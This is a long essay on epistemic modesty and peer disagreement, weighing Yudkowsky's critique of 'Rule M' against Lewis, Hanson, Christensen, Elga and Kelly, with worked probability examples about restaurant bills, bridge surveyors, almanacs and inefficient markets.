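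This is a good answer to anyone who demands a rule that nobody could misuse, but it doesn't show that all rules are equally easy to misuse. One reader of the chapter objected that some programming languages catch whole classes of mistakes automatically. Similarly, "write down dated predictions" restrains a self-deceiver more than "reason carefully" does. Flon's Law also doesn't help the engineer if she asks the crackpot question about herself, because she wants to know how much her own conviction is worth when most people with a similar conviction are wrong, not how to reform crackpots.

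Yudkowsky argues that people should condition on all their evidence, which means working out how probable something is given everything they know. He takes this requirement from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Under it, someone who knows A, B and C may not leave out B because they dislike the conclusion it supports. Someone who knows Bayes's theorem should therefore ask how accurate people who know it are, not how accurate people are in general. Yudkowsky thinks that modesty breaks this requirement. In his view, a modest person replaces everything they have observed about their own methods with the statement "I use a method that I think is good", and then asks how well people who could say that usually do.

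He traces this habit partly to sound research on planning. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first described their plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so they would have predicted better by asking when they usually finish. In *Blind Empiricism*, Yudkowsky accepts this result but argues that it applies where the new case closely resembles the old ones, as one year's shopping resembles another's. He contrasts this with the case of an entrepreneur who expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry, although his customers would use the product quite differently. The entrepreneur had not worked out how many people the product would help, because he thought that trying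 to do so would lead to fantasy.

Yudkowsky says that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw a sensible formal theory behind it and saw modest people outperforming him and others. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that forecasting tournaments already show modest people doing better. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, careful averages of many people's forecasts beat almost every individual. Another reader answered that the same research had identified "superforecasters", who do better than the typical participant year after year. The first reader saw no conflict, since no version of modesty treats everyone as a peer. Both readers were right about the tournaments, but most disputes with experts lack the scores that show which forecasters have been more accurate.

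### Rule M

Yudkowsky then states the principle he thinks lies behind the crackpot question and calls it Rule M, for modesty. It has two suppositions and an instruction.

1. Let X be a very general belief that covers many specific ones, X1, X2, X3 and so on. Suppose that the people who hold any of these, taken together as one class, have an average level of fallibility F.
2. Suppose also that most of them think that their own specific belief is unlike the rest, that they are unlike most people in the class, and that they are less fallible than its average member.
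3. Then, when you assess your own fallibility, take into account only that you belong to X, and expect it to be F. Do not take into account that you hold X3, or ask how fallible the holders of X3 are.

In his example, X is the belief that one's way of forming beliefs is better than average. One person believes X because of faith in the Bible, a second because of faith in the words of Muhammad, and a third because they follow Bayes's theorem. The third can cite the Dutch book argument, which shows that people whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Under Rule M, all three must expect to be equally fallible.

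If nearly everyone in a group claims to be an exception, we cannot tell who the exceptions are from the claim alone. Rule M is sound to that extent, but it also forbids people to use any facts that might support the claim. Yudkowsky tries to refute the rule with three cases in which he thinks it leads to absurd conclusions.

Most people's black boxes produce the belief that God exists. Yudkowsky asked the defender of the black-box picture why he didn't believe it too, and he replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky then asked why he couldn't himself say the same about "collapse" theories in quantum mechanics, on which measuring a particle forces it into one definite state. If the defender may overrule a majority of boxes about God, he is deciding for himself when to trust his own reasoning. He might count only members of America's National Academy of Sciences, who mostly don't believe in God, but religious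 people could equally count only their own priests.

Lewis has a better answer than "just no", because he weights opinions instead of counting them. He published the credences his method gave him on several awkward questions, as the researcher Carl Shulman had suggested.

| Claim | Lewis's credence | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.1 | Better-informed people tend not to believe, but some excellent reasoners do |
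| People have free will of a kind that determinism would rule out | 0.1 | A fair-sized minority of philosophers and other intelligent people accept it |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.005 | Christianity is one of many possible forms of theism, and historians' views count against it |
| Cold fusion has occurred | 0.00001 | Scientists overwhelmingly reject it |
| Extrasensory perception exists | 0.000001 | Most scientists reject it, and its researchers have predicted badly |

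None of these figures is absurd, so the example of God refutes only a version of modesty that counts everyone equally. But Lewis's figure depends almost entirely on how people's opinions are weighted. Yudkowsky suggests that a simple worldwide average might put the probability that God exists at about 80%, and Lewis gets from there to 10% by judging whom to discount and by how much. Lewis admits that such judgments leave room for fudging, including towards what one already believed.

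A reader of the chapter suggested that modest people could instead reply that consistent defenders of modesty don't recommend it for everyone on every question. They think particular people, usually including themselves, should distrust their own reasoning on particular kinds of question, which need not include belief in God. This avoids the contradiction but makes modesty much less general. Its defenders now need a way to tell which questions call for deference, which is also what Yudkowsky says people need.

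The first AI system far more intelligent than any human would know that many psychiatric patients have believed the same about themselves, and that all of them were wrong. It would remember being built by software engineers, but a patient could claim equally detailed memories of being chosen by God. Yudkowsky says that if the AI followed Rule M, it should conclude that it is a patient. Everyone who has held this belief so far has been mistaken, so the rule would give the AI no chance of being right, whatever it could do.

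Lewis could reply that the system should show people what it can do, as he recommends to anyone with private evidence. If it proves theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove, it has evidence that no patient had and that other people can check. The example therefore refutes Rule M but not Lewis's position.

People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually don't realise that they are dreaming. Yudkowsky argues that if you may consider only that you seem to be awake, you should give yourself a 67% chance of being awake now. He overstates the problem somewhat, because people don't spend the whole night believing that they are awake. If you spent two hours in dreams that you took for waking life, and sixteen hours awake, the chance would be 16/18, or 89%. But even that is far too low for someone reading a page in daylight. Yudkowsky's own view is that people who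 are dreaming don't know it, "but when you are awake, you know you are awake."

The philosopher Bernard Williams had defended this asymmetry in his 1978 book on Descartes, and *Dreams, agency, and judgement* (Soteriou 2017) explains his argument. Being able to tell whether you are in some state seems to require both recognizing when you are in it and recognizing when you are not. People can have the second ability without the first. The dead can't tell that they are dead, but this gives the living no reason to wonder whether they are alive. Williams thought that dreaming, like being drugged or very drunk, leaves people unable to reach rational conclusions about anything. Their failure to notice that they are dreaming therefore doesn't show that people who are awake, and can reason, would fail to notice that they are awake.

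The argument is convincing for dreams but less so for crackpots. A dreamer reasons badly about everything. A crank may do his job well, manage his money sensibly and go wrong on only one subject, so his failure to notice is a better guide to what the engineer might miss. A closer comparison is Williams's example of pilots who run short of oxygen at high altitude. Their fingernails turn blue, but they also become overconfident and neglect such signs. A healthy pilot can still learn that he is fine by looking at his nails, because their colour doesn't depend on how confident he feels. The engineer needs a similar check, such as dated predictions that someone else has scored.

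Ernest Sosa proposed a bolder defence: dreaming is a kind of imagining, so people in dreams only imagine that they believe things. Anyone who really believes "I am awake" must then be right. Soteriou objects that even if this theory is true, it can reassure you only if you can know by reflection that it is true. The engineer faces the same difficulty with her explanation of why she differs from a crank. The explanation may be correct, but it can raise her confidence only as far as she has reason to accept it. One reader of Yudkowsky's chapter reported having once, in a dream, made his argument about being awake.

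### A thousand people who think they are exceptional

A made-up example illustrates the dispute. Suppose that 1,000 people each think they have exceptional judgment, and 20 of them are right. They all take a public test, which 80% of the exceptional people and 5% of the others pass. Since 16 exceptional people and 49 others pass, someone who passes has a 16/65 chance, or about 25%, of being exceptional, compared with about 0.4% for someone who fails.

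If there is no public test and all 1,000 people only feel that they have passed one, that feeling leaves everyone's chance at 2%. Many real signs fall between these two cases. Suppose people take the test privately, and 30% of those who fail convince themselves that they passed.

| What a person has to go on | Exceptional people in this position | Others in this position | Chance of being exceptional |
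|---|---|---|---|
| Only their high opinion of themselves | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| A public pass | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| A feeling of having passed, which everyone shares | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| A belief that they passed, which 30% of those who failed also hold | about 17 | about 328 | 5% |

The test clearly refutes Rule M, which supports Yudkowsky. Under the rule, everyone who passes should keep saying 2%, when the right answer is twelve times higher. This holds even though people who failed could claim to have passed, and they too think they are unlike the rest. Someone who also passed a second, independent test with the same pass rates would have a chance of about 84%.

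The arithmetic supports Lewis at least as much. Three quarters of those who pass are still not exceptional, so passing doesn't justify much confidence. An outsider who saw the results would also put the chance that someone who passed is exceptional at 25%, and the person who passed has no reason to put it higher. The last row of the table should worry Yudkowsky most, because even moderate self-deception destroys most of the test's value. Whether "I have studied biases and practised avoiding them" works more like a public pass or a shared feeling is a factual question that can't be settled by the arithmetic.

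### When Yudkowsky defers

Yudkowsky does defer to some people, and his main example is a mistake he made. He and his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs. He thought they should write a careful script for the leaders of local LessWrong meetups, while Salamon thought they should find some volunteers, improvise a lesson and see what happened. Yudkowsky expected an improvised lesson to fail, and since most attempts to correct biases fail, he thought one more failure would teach them little. They spent about two months on the script. It failed miserably by his standards when an experienced meetup leader read it to a group.

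He concluded that he should test improvised versions early, and that training teachers at central workshops would work better than sending out scripts. He also resolved to avoid disagreeing with Salamon once both of them knew that they disagreed and why. She had heard his reasons and still disagreed, and he had wrongly judged that he was more likely to be right in a situation like this. He inferred that he was no better than she was at telling which of two people is thinking more clearly. In his view, this is the condition that makes something like Aumann's theorem apply to real people. He did not base his resolution on Salamon often being right, since he thinks he often is too, and he hadn't kept count of whose first guesses were better. He needs no such lesson to defer to a physicist about photons, because he already expects the physicist to know more.

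Yudkowsky's other example is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had been confident that Bostrom could achieve nothing within a university and ought to leave. Bostrom then founded a research institute at one, and Yudkowsky decided that he had been wrong about the university and wrong to be so sure when Bostrom disagreed. He also learned that Bostrom had recognised the importance of AI alignment three years before he did. They still disagree about how useful it is to study "oracle" AI, which would only answer questions, but Yudkowsky re-examines the idea from time to time because Bostrom thinks it might matter. Lewis would say that this is not enough, and that someone who regards Bostrom as a peer should already have moved halfway towards Bostrom's view.

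Yudkowsky argues that ordinary modesty would not have prevented his mistake with Salamon, because neither represented a majority or was an academic authority, and an outsider comparing their records at teaching rationality would have backed him. A reader replied that an outsider would have trusted neither and told them to ask an experienced teacher. Another reader doubted that teachers were clearly the right experts, and believed that a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, the workshop organisation that Salamon later headed, had a doctorate in maths or science education. The first reader's point is fair, because under Lewis's rule people should look for the best available experts, not choose between two amateurs.

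The example also shows a drawback of Yudkowsky's approach. He learned to defer to Salamon only after two months of wasted work. The engineer will never run a joint project with most of the economists she disagrees with, so she won't get such a clear correction from them.

### Whose view is Rule M?

Yudkowsky says defenders of modesty had hardly formalised their view, and he wrote Rule M to capture what he thought was their central idea. The rule fits the black-box picture and the crackpot question quite well, but it doesn't fit Lewis's view that people should correct for any bias they know they have. When Lewis discusses people with a reputation for being right against the experts, he considers how that group performs instead of grouping them with all contrarians. Rule M would forbid treating them separately. Lewis still advises them to bet on the consensus, because he thinks even they are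 wrong more often than right.

Refuting Rule M doesn't refute Lewis. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what to assume when there is little evidence about who is more reliable. Lewis treats comparably informed people as peers unless he has a specific reason not to, whereas Yudkowsky relies on his own estimate of each person's reliability unless he has a specific reason to distrust it. Yudkowsky argues that if the average person on the street reasoned like Salamon or Bostrom, the world would look extremely different. This is a good reason not to treat everyone as a peer, but Lewis doesn't ask for that. The engineer is disagreeing with labour economists, and the state of the world is much weaker evidence of how she compares with them.

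### Hanson's review and the right to disagree

Robin Hanson, whose paper with Cowen Yudkowsky cites, pressed this point in a review of the book. Hanson (2017), in *Why Be Contrarian?*, picks out three things that Yudkowsky thinks his readers can hope to do:

- improve substantially on humanity's knowledge, at most twice in a lifetime and after years of work;
- about once a year, put together existing unorthodox ideas into something that beats the best available advice for themselves alone;
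- often, pick the right side in a dispute between experts.

Hanson thinks few people would dispute the first claim, and that the book does an excellent job of supporting the second. Officials choose road signs partly to please residents who want less traffic, so a driver with a map can sometimes find a better route. Doctors tend to recommend too much treatment, and investment advisers too much trading. But a person who does better than official advice because the officials have other aims need not disagree with any well-informed person about the facts.

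Readers would use the third claim most often, but Hanson finds little support for it. Yudkowsky lists signs of good judgment, such as using Bayes's theorem or knowing about sunk costs, but offers no evidence that they work in practice, or that they make enough difference to justify disagreements as large as he allows. To pick the winner of a dispute between experts, a reader must also judge better than those experts, not just better than the public. In the made-up example, the engineer's pass is strong evidence that she reasons better than the public, because only 5% of ordinary people pass. If 80% of the economists would pass too, it is no evidence that she reasons better than they do.

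Hanson's best guess is that Yudkowsky thinks he and his associates differ from others mainly in how much they care about the truth. People on many sides of many disputes believe this about themselves, and most of them must be wrong. Hanson allows one exception, for someone trying to make a big advance, who may do well to assume that they reason better than others within that subject. If only unusually good reasoners have much chance of success, a person who makes this assumption wrongly would probably have failed anyway. This is a reason to work as if the assumption were true, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

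The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied with "You Have the Right to Think", a list of rights in the style of a founding charter. They include the right to decide which experts are probably right when they disagree, and the right to disagree with a consensus of experts, given enough evidence. In the discussion that followed, he complained that Hanson was holding Yudkowsky to a standard that nobody applies to experts, who don't have to prove that good thinking helps them think well. He also argued that you can form a view without reasoning better than the experts, as long as your observations and analysis add something they haven't fully taken into account.

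Mowshowitz is right that useful evidence need not come from a superior mind, but weak evidence justifies only a small change in confidence. Suppose the experts are evenly split, so the engineer starts at 50%. If her own analysis gives a result that is one and a half times as likely if one side is right as if the other is, she should move to 60% for that side. To reach 90%, she would need a result that is nine times as likely. Mowshowitz accepted that the size of the effect was a legitimate question, and it is the question that matters most to someone who wants to be confident.

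His list also includes a right to disagree with someone who you believe has all your facts and reasoning, and better judgment. Constantin (2017), in *the right to be wrong*, points out that if you do this, you are more likely to be mistaken, more or less by definition. She suggests that "right" must mean something else. It might mean that others should not punish or shame you for a false belief, that discovery requires risk because scientists test many hypotheses that turn out false, or that people need room to consider possibilities without flinching from every error. Constantin defends all three, but warns that habits that reliably lead people into error won't help them discover anything.

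## Whether disputed reasoning may count against those who dispute it

The retired engineer could go further than claiming a right to disagree. She has read the economists' case for the wage rise and found it weak, so she may conclude that people who accept it are poor judges of labour markets. They would then not be her peers, and even Lewis's rule wouldn't require her to defer to them. People who call a whole field incompetent often reason this way, and Yudkowsky may do so in his judgment of alignment researchers. Bad arguments are a sign of bad judgment, but anyone, including someone whose own argument is the bad one, can use this reasoning to dismiss any number of opponents.

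### One bill and two answers

The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, tests the step with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends often eat together, and each works out in their head an equal share of the bill plus a 20% tip. When they have disagreed in the past, checking with a calculator has shown each of them to be right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45, and neither is tired or has drunk more than usual. Even philosophers who generally favour standing firm in disagreements tend to agree that the friend who got $43 should now think that answer hardly more likely to be right than $45.

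She could resist by reasoning that her share is $43, so her friend has made a mistake, which gives her no reason to doubt her own answer. If the bill was $71.20, she is right, since half the total including the tip is $42.72. But her friend's answer raised the question of whether she had made a mistake, and she has used the same calculation to settle it. This violates Christensen's Independence principle, under which a person deciding whether to change her opinion must not use the reasoning behind it to judge how much someone else's opinion is worth.

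The principle still allows many reasons for discounting people. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, imagines a listener at a school music contest who is sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. She then learns that the man in the next seat, who thinks Aksel played better, is Aksel's father. She can discount his opinion because she already believed, before hearing either performance, that parents overrate their children. The engineer may likewise cite the economists' forecasting record, but not their failure to see that this wage rise will cost jobs.

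Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, shows what happens if disputed reasoning may count against those who dispute it. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose that whenever they disagree about the winner, one of them thinks she is 70% likely to be right. After a hundred disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about seventy and be almost certain that she is the better judge, although she has only checked her friend's answers against her own. Elga calls this absurd even if she really is better, because nothing has tested it. A critic who says that a field keeps getting things wrong makes the same mistake if the only record of its errors is the critic's own opinion.

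### When the other answer is absurd

Suppose the friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first diner can surely stay confident, although her main reason for rejecting $280 seems to be that it conflicts with her own calculation. Elga's solution is to ask who she would have expected to be right, before seeing the bill, if they disagreed and her friend's answer struck her as insane. She would probably have said herself. Her confidence comes from that earlier expectation, so she hasn't used the disputed sum to judge her friend.

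This depends on only one of the friends finding the other's answer absurd. If the other friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each has had to back down in about half of such standoffs, Elga thinks they should again consider themselves equally likely to be right. People who find an expert consensus ridiculous should therefore check whether the experts find their view equally ridiculous, and how such standoffs have usually ended.

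In a harder case, the first diner works out the bill on paper, checks it, and repeats the calculation several times on a reliable calculator, always getting $43. Her friend appears to do the same but always gets $45. Many people think the first diner may stay confident here too. Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that how much a disagreement should lower a person's confidence depends on how justifiably confident she was beforehand and what she knows about her own situation. The diner knows that she isn't exhausted or suffering side effects from medication, but she knows much less about her friend's condition. Christensen adds that she also knows she isn't joking.

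Lackey concludes that Independence is false, because the diner suspects her friend only after hearing "$45". Christensen accepts most of her explanation but argues that it is compatible with Independence. To illustrate, suppose people make ordinary slips in 5% of mental calculations, but in only one in a million that they have checked repeatedly. There is also a one in 1,000 chance that the friend is joking, drunk or only pretending to do the sum. The diner can put her own chance of this at one in 10,000.

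| Method | Chance that the friend is wrong | Chance that the diner is wrong | If they disagree, chance that the friend is the one who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 5.1% | 5.01% | Just over 50% |
| Repeated checking | 0.1001% | 0.0101% | About 91% |

Checking makes an ordinary slip so unlikely that the disagreement probably has a strange explanation, and the diner can rule out most strange explanations in her own case. She could have worked all this out before the bill arrived. It depends on how reliable her method is, not on the answer it gave her, so Christensen seems right that the case doesn't refute Independence.

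However, high confidence and self-knowledge are not always enough. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, adapts an old example in which Keith sees a man he takes to be his student Tom steal a library book. Keith's colleague Terence replies that Tom had said he would be thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith knows that he himself is sober and that Terence might not be, but this does not rule out the twin, so Keith should become less sure that the thief was Tom.

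Self-knowledge helps even less against a group. Christensen, following the philosopher Maja Spener, imagines ten professors on each side of a question. One of them knows that she is sober and sincere, but to explain the disagreement this way, she would have to believe that all ten opponents were drunk, joking or malfunctioning, and that her nine allies were not. The engineer is in a similar position. She knows that she is sober, but nobody thinks drunkenness explains her disagreement with the economists. If her education or political sympathies have misled her, she probably won't have noticed.

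### Does it matter who is actually right?

Some philosophers find it hard to accept that Independence treats the diner who calculated correctly the same as the one who made a mistake. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, asks whether you can rationally keep a belief that others reject when you have no discernible advantage over them. Elga calls Kelly's early answer the "right-reasons view". On this view, what each person should do typically depends on who actually judged the evidence correctly. That person may keep her belief, and the person who disagrees with her should switch.

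Kelly later gave disagreement more weight. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he defended the "Total Evidence View", on which people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. Christensen retells two of his examples. In one, the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, but only one peer holds that credence and the other holds 0.8. Giving both views equal weight moves both peers to 0.5, although only one of them had misread the evidence. In the other, the evidence again supports 0.2, but the peers hold 0.7 and 0.9 and settle on 0.8. Kelly doubts that two people can make a belief reasonable just by averaging their mistakes.

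Christensen agrees that 0.8 is unreasonable, but replies that a rule about disagreement covers only how to respond to one piece of evidence and can't be expected to correct every earlier mistake. The peer who started at 0.2 can reasonably move to 0.5 because she has met new evidence, even though it is misleading. The peer who started at 0.8 is still at fault at 0.5, because he should also have corrected his reading of the original evidence.

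Christensen also objects to simply weighing the original reasons against the disagreement. A bill of $71.20 cannot produce a share of $45, so if the diner gave the mathematical reasons their full force, she would stay just as confident even if a roomful of mathematicians disagreed, or if she learned that she had taken a drug that imperceptibly distorts algebraic reasoning. Anyone who thinks she should be less sure in these cases must allow her to set aside some of her reasoning.

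This is a strong argument for some form of Independence. Kelly's early view may give an outsider who knows the answer a fair way to judge both parties, but it is much less useful to the parties themselves. The engineer and the economists both think they have read the evidence correctly, so if they are advised to stand firm when they are right, each side will conclude that it may stand firm.

Philosophers still dispute what reasoning people must set aside. People can't set aside everything that supports a belief, since they would then have nothing left with which to judge the other person. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the disputed steps. If the friend accepts that the share before rounding is $42.72 but still says $45, the diner may use the agreed figure against her. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, asks whether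 the principle excludes a particular piece of reasoning or all reasoning of that type. If it excludes only the original calculation, the diner can do the sum again and count the result as new evidence. This would help if the diner had misread a digit, but an engineer who has misunderstood labour markets will probably find her argument just as convincing each time she rereads it.

*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers several counterexamples to the principle and proposes a revised version that avoids them. Christensen (2018) acknowledges apparent counterexamples, and that it is unclear why people should have to ignore evidence they plainly possess. *More Hope for Conciliationism* leaves open whether evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning, called "higher-order evidence", should affect beliefs about the subject itself, but argues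 that if it should, people probably ought to move towards their peers' views. The drug example makes it hard to deny that such evidence should affect those beliefs.

### Judging a panel of surveyors

A made-up example shows how much the source of a low opinion matters. A council asks a panel of surveyors whether an old bridge can safely carry lorries, and they say it can. A retired bridge inspector reads the same documents and disagrees. Past tests show that she is right about 80% of such bridges, so based on her judgment alone, there is an 80% chance that this one is unsafe. She is 90% sure that the panel is competent. A competent panel would be right 95% of the time, and an incompetent one half the time. If her errors are independent of the panel's, she should lower her credence that the bridge is unsafe to about 30%.

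She then looks up ten bridges that the panel judged before anyone tested them and finds that it was right about seven. A competent panel would rarely do so badly, so her credence that this one is competent falls to 45%, and her credence that the bridge is unsafe rises to 63%.

Suppose instead that she never finds those records. She reasons that the bridge is unsafe, that the panel approved it anyway, and that a competent panel would make such a mistake only one time in twenty. Taking for granted that the bridge is unsafe, she lowers her credence in the panel's competence to 47%, and uses this figure to decide how much to trust its verdict on the bridge.

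| How she judges the panel | Credence that it is competent | Credence that the bridge is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial opinion | 90% | 30% |
| It was right about seven of ten tested bridges | 45% | 63% |
| She assumes it is wrong about this bridge | 47% | 62% |

The bottom two rows are almost identical, but only the records justify her figures. When she assumes that the panel is wrong, she counts her own view of the bridge twice, once to discredit the panel and again to decide whether the bridge is unsafe. She can check for this by asking what would have changed if she had thought the bridge was safe. The panel's poor record would have counted against it just as much, but her assumption about this bridge would have made the panel look better.

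She could also use an arithmetic mistake by the panel, such as a wrong total for its own figures on the weight of the deck. She can find this error without relying on her view that the bridge is unsafe, and the surveyors could confirm it with a calculator.

The disagreement itself should lower her credence in the panel's competence from 90% to 81%, if she treats her own judgment as 80% reliable. This reduction obeys Independence because it depends on how reliable she is, not on her reasons for thinking the bridge unsafe. But the 30% in the top row already reflects it, so she can't use the disagreement to discount the panel again.

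### The philosophers of vagueness

Readers of Lewis's essay argued over a real example, in which one of them found "supervaluationism" extremely implausible although he had read less about vagueness than many cleverer philosophers who accept it. On this theory, a vague statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "He is bald or he isn't" can therefore be true of a man with thinning hair even though neither half is true by itself. The reader proposed to stop treating these philosophers as peers on this question. He said he was doing so because he could explain where their arguments failed, not merely because they rejected his conclusion. He thought it appropriate to treat AI researchers who disagreed with him about the risks of AI the same way.

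Lewis replied that the reader should become less confident in his own arguments instead. If all philosophers accepted supervaluationism, Lewis would want the reader to accept it too, even if it still looked false to him. Lewis expected that people who trust experts less for disagreeing with them would do worse than people who doubt themselves. His example was a crackpot who thinks there are as many real numbers as whole numbers, and decides that mathematicians must all be fools because they disagree.

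The reader's distinction between rejecting his conclusion and rejecting his reasons doesn't help him much, because Independence excludes the reasons too. His better argument concerns an otherwise intelligent person who denies an obvious truth, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun. Lewis would presumably let this denial count against her judgment on the next question, so why shouldn't it count against her on this one?

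Lewis answered that almost everyone else accepts such truths, and that their agreement is evidence that she has gone wrong. This is a good answer, and it suggests a more general test. You may hold an error against somebody once something other than your own disputed reasoning shows that it is an error. Another of the reader's obvious truths was that if "a or b" is true, then a and b can't both be untrue. He noted that supervaluationists deny this, so he could hardly use it as neutral evidence against them.

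### People who are wrong about nearly everything

Independence may seem to keep you from dismissing people whom nobody should take seriously. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that Elvis told him, from a waffle, that most people are deluded. The man disputes nearly everything you believe, including that you are sane. If you must set all those beliefs aside, you have almost nothing left with which to judge him.

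Christensen replies that Independence covers only how to assess the foil-hat man, not what to do when you have no independent grounds for judging him. He prefers a rule on which you move towards other people's views only as far as you have independent reason to trust their judgment. The alternative, moving towards anyone you can't independently show to be less reliable than you, would lead to doubting almost everything. Under Christensen's rule, you can keep your beliefs in the foil-hat man's case because you have no independent reason to trust his judgment. Christensen applies the same rule to people who reject evolution because it contradicts an ancient text.

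A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, makes a similar case against treating everyone you argue with as an equal. Richard, who wrote it, argues that no neutral procedure can show why anyone should trust him over an "Anti-Richard" who makes the opposite judgments, so people have to examine the claims directly. A commenter replied that without some reason to think either man's judgment tracks the truth, trusting one over the other is no better than tossing a coin. He added that people can trust the common view that jumping off a cliff is deadly because those who thought otherwise are dead. Errors about most disputed questions are not exposed so quickly.

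Christensen's rule doesn't help the engineer much, because she has many independent reasons to respect the economists, including their training and their knowledge of the data. She might argue that they can't be competent because she disagrees with them about so many things. Christensen uses almanacs to show when this inference works. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of facts, and the other 1% come from a bad publisher and are right about only 1% of facts. You know that yours comes from a good publisher, and you compare it with a stranger's on a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions. The figures below follow from these assumptions.

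| Disagreements in a row | Chance that the stranger's almanac is a dreadful one | Chance that yours is right about the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.7% |

One disagreement should make you much less confident, but several should restore your confidence, because they suggest that the stranger's almanac is dreadful. You can infer this only because you already knew that yours was good. If both almanacs were equally likely to be dreadful, yours would have a 50% chance of being right about the first fact however many times they disagreed, because you would know that one was probably worthless but not which. If your almanac disagreed with fifty others that agreed with one another, you should suspect your own, unless the fifty were reprints of the same book.

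### Disputes between schools of thought

Giving peers equal weight seems to require people to suspend judgment about almost everything controversial. Elga tries to avoid this conclusion with the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, and about whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth has been wrong about most of the related questions. So she doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

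One objection is that Ann is still using disputed beliefs to discredit Beth, and should perhaps treat the whole cluster of questions as one disagreement and set all of it aside. Elga replies that there would then be no fact about how reliable Ann considers Beth. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but they disagree about how far these abilities predict good moral judgment. The equal weight view therefore has no definite implication for the whole cluster, and Ann needn't suspend judgment.

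Christensen doubts that the common ground disappears so completely, since Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure on Ann to change her mind weakens gradually as they disagree about more things. This is more plausible than a sudden point at which she has no opinion of Beth. On either account, Ann may have little reason to move towards Beth's view, but this gives her no independent evidence that Beth reasons badly.

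Elga accepts that on his view, people should defer most to those who already agree with them about related questions. He thinks they should still listen to their opponents' arguments, and should move a fair way towards friends who differ from them only slightly. But two rival schools of thought can each use his argument to discount the other. The two schools would be more accurate on average if they adopted a view midway between their own, as Adam and Beatrice would be with their oak. An outsider also has no reason to accept either school's low opinion of the other.

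Disputes in academic philosophy offer more common ground. Christensen observes that philosophers who are allies on one question are often opponents on the next, so no philosopher can plausibly claim that the honest or clever ones are all on her side. This check is missing when the same people oppose each other on every question. Long-running disagreement can also count against both sides. Christensen cites Hilary Kornblith's argument that if philosophers still can't agree after so long, their methods must be unreliable, and a philosopher can't exempt herself by pointing out that those methods led her to the right answer.

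The engineer's dispute looks more like the restaurant bill than the case of Ann and Beth. She and the economists agree on what a job is and how to count the people who have one, so they could name in advance the employment figures that would show she was wrong. If she rejects every such test by claiming that only someone who shares her theory can interpret the figures, she loses her neutral grounds for calling the economists incompetent.

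## When an outsider can know that a field is failing

The retired engineer can look at the economists' incentives if she wants to doubt them without assuming that she is right about wages. She can find out how economists get jobs, who checks their forecasts and what happens to those who forecast badly. Someone who expected the wage rise to cause no job losses could check the same facts and agree about them. Much of *Inadequate Equilibria* explains how to examine a field's incentives, starting with markets.

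### Efficient, exploitable and adequate

A price is efficient, relative to a person, if that person can't predict how it will move on average. For example, you might think a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15, and will otherwise stay where it is. The possible gains and losses cancel out, so you can't expect to profit by buying it or by betting against it. An efficient price needn't be fair, and somebody who knows more than you may still find it predictable. Yudkowsky thinks people estimate the short-term relative prices of heavily traded shares better than they estimate anything else. Firms pay very able people to find errors in these prices, traders soon learn whether they were right, and anyone who spots an error can profit by trading, which also corrects the price.

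An outsider can exploit a market or a field if she can outdo the people in it and gain by doing so, and being right isn't always enough for that. Suppose 10,000 houses are for sale in a town where 20,000 buyers believe that prices only rise and 10,000 fund managers expect a crash. If the houses were shares, the managers could sell them short by borrowing some, selling them, and buying them back at a lower price after the fall. Their selling would bring the price down now. Nobody can short a house, so the optimists keep bidding against one another and prices stay too high. An outsider may therefore be right that a house is overpriced, but she should be much slower to believe that she has found a bargain, because any of the managers could have bought it.

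Yudkowsky met a similar obstacle during the American presidential election of 2016. The betting market PredictIt put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60%, while BetFair, a larger market, put it at 80%. But PredictIt charged fees and capped each bet at $850, and after tax he could have expected to make little more than $30. Without those obstacles, other traders would already have closed the gap.

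Adequacy concerns results, not prices. Medicine would be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if doctors and officials had already taken every known opportunity to do so. Yudkowsky's main example of inadequacy is intravenous food for babies who can't digest normally. American hospitals used a version whose fat came from soybean oil, which he blames for brain damage, liver damage and deaths, although Boston Children's Hospital had a version made with fish oil. In a small trial of babies who already had liver damage, 4 of the 42 who received fish oil died or needed a transplant, compared with 18 of the 49 who received soybean oil. An outsider could read about this in a popular book but couldn't easily make money from it, because for years it was illegal to sell the fish-oil version across state lines.

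| Case | Could an outsider know better? | Could she gain by it? |
|---|---|---|
| The price of a heavily traded share | Almost never | No |
| An overpriced house | Quite possibly | Only by not buying it, or by selling if she owns it |
| A neglected treatment | Quite possibly | Rarely in money or fame, but perhaps in one patient's health |

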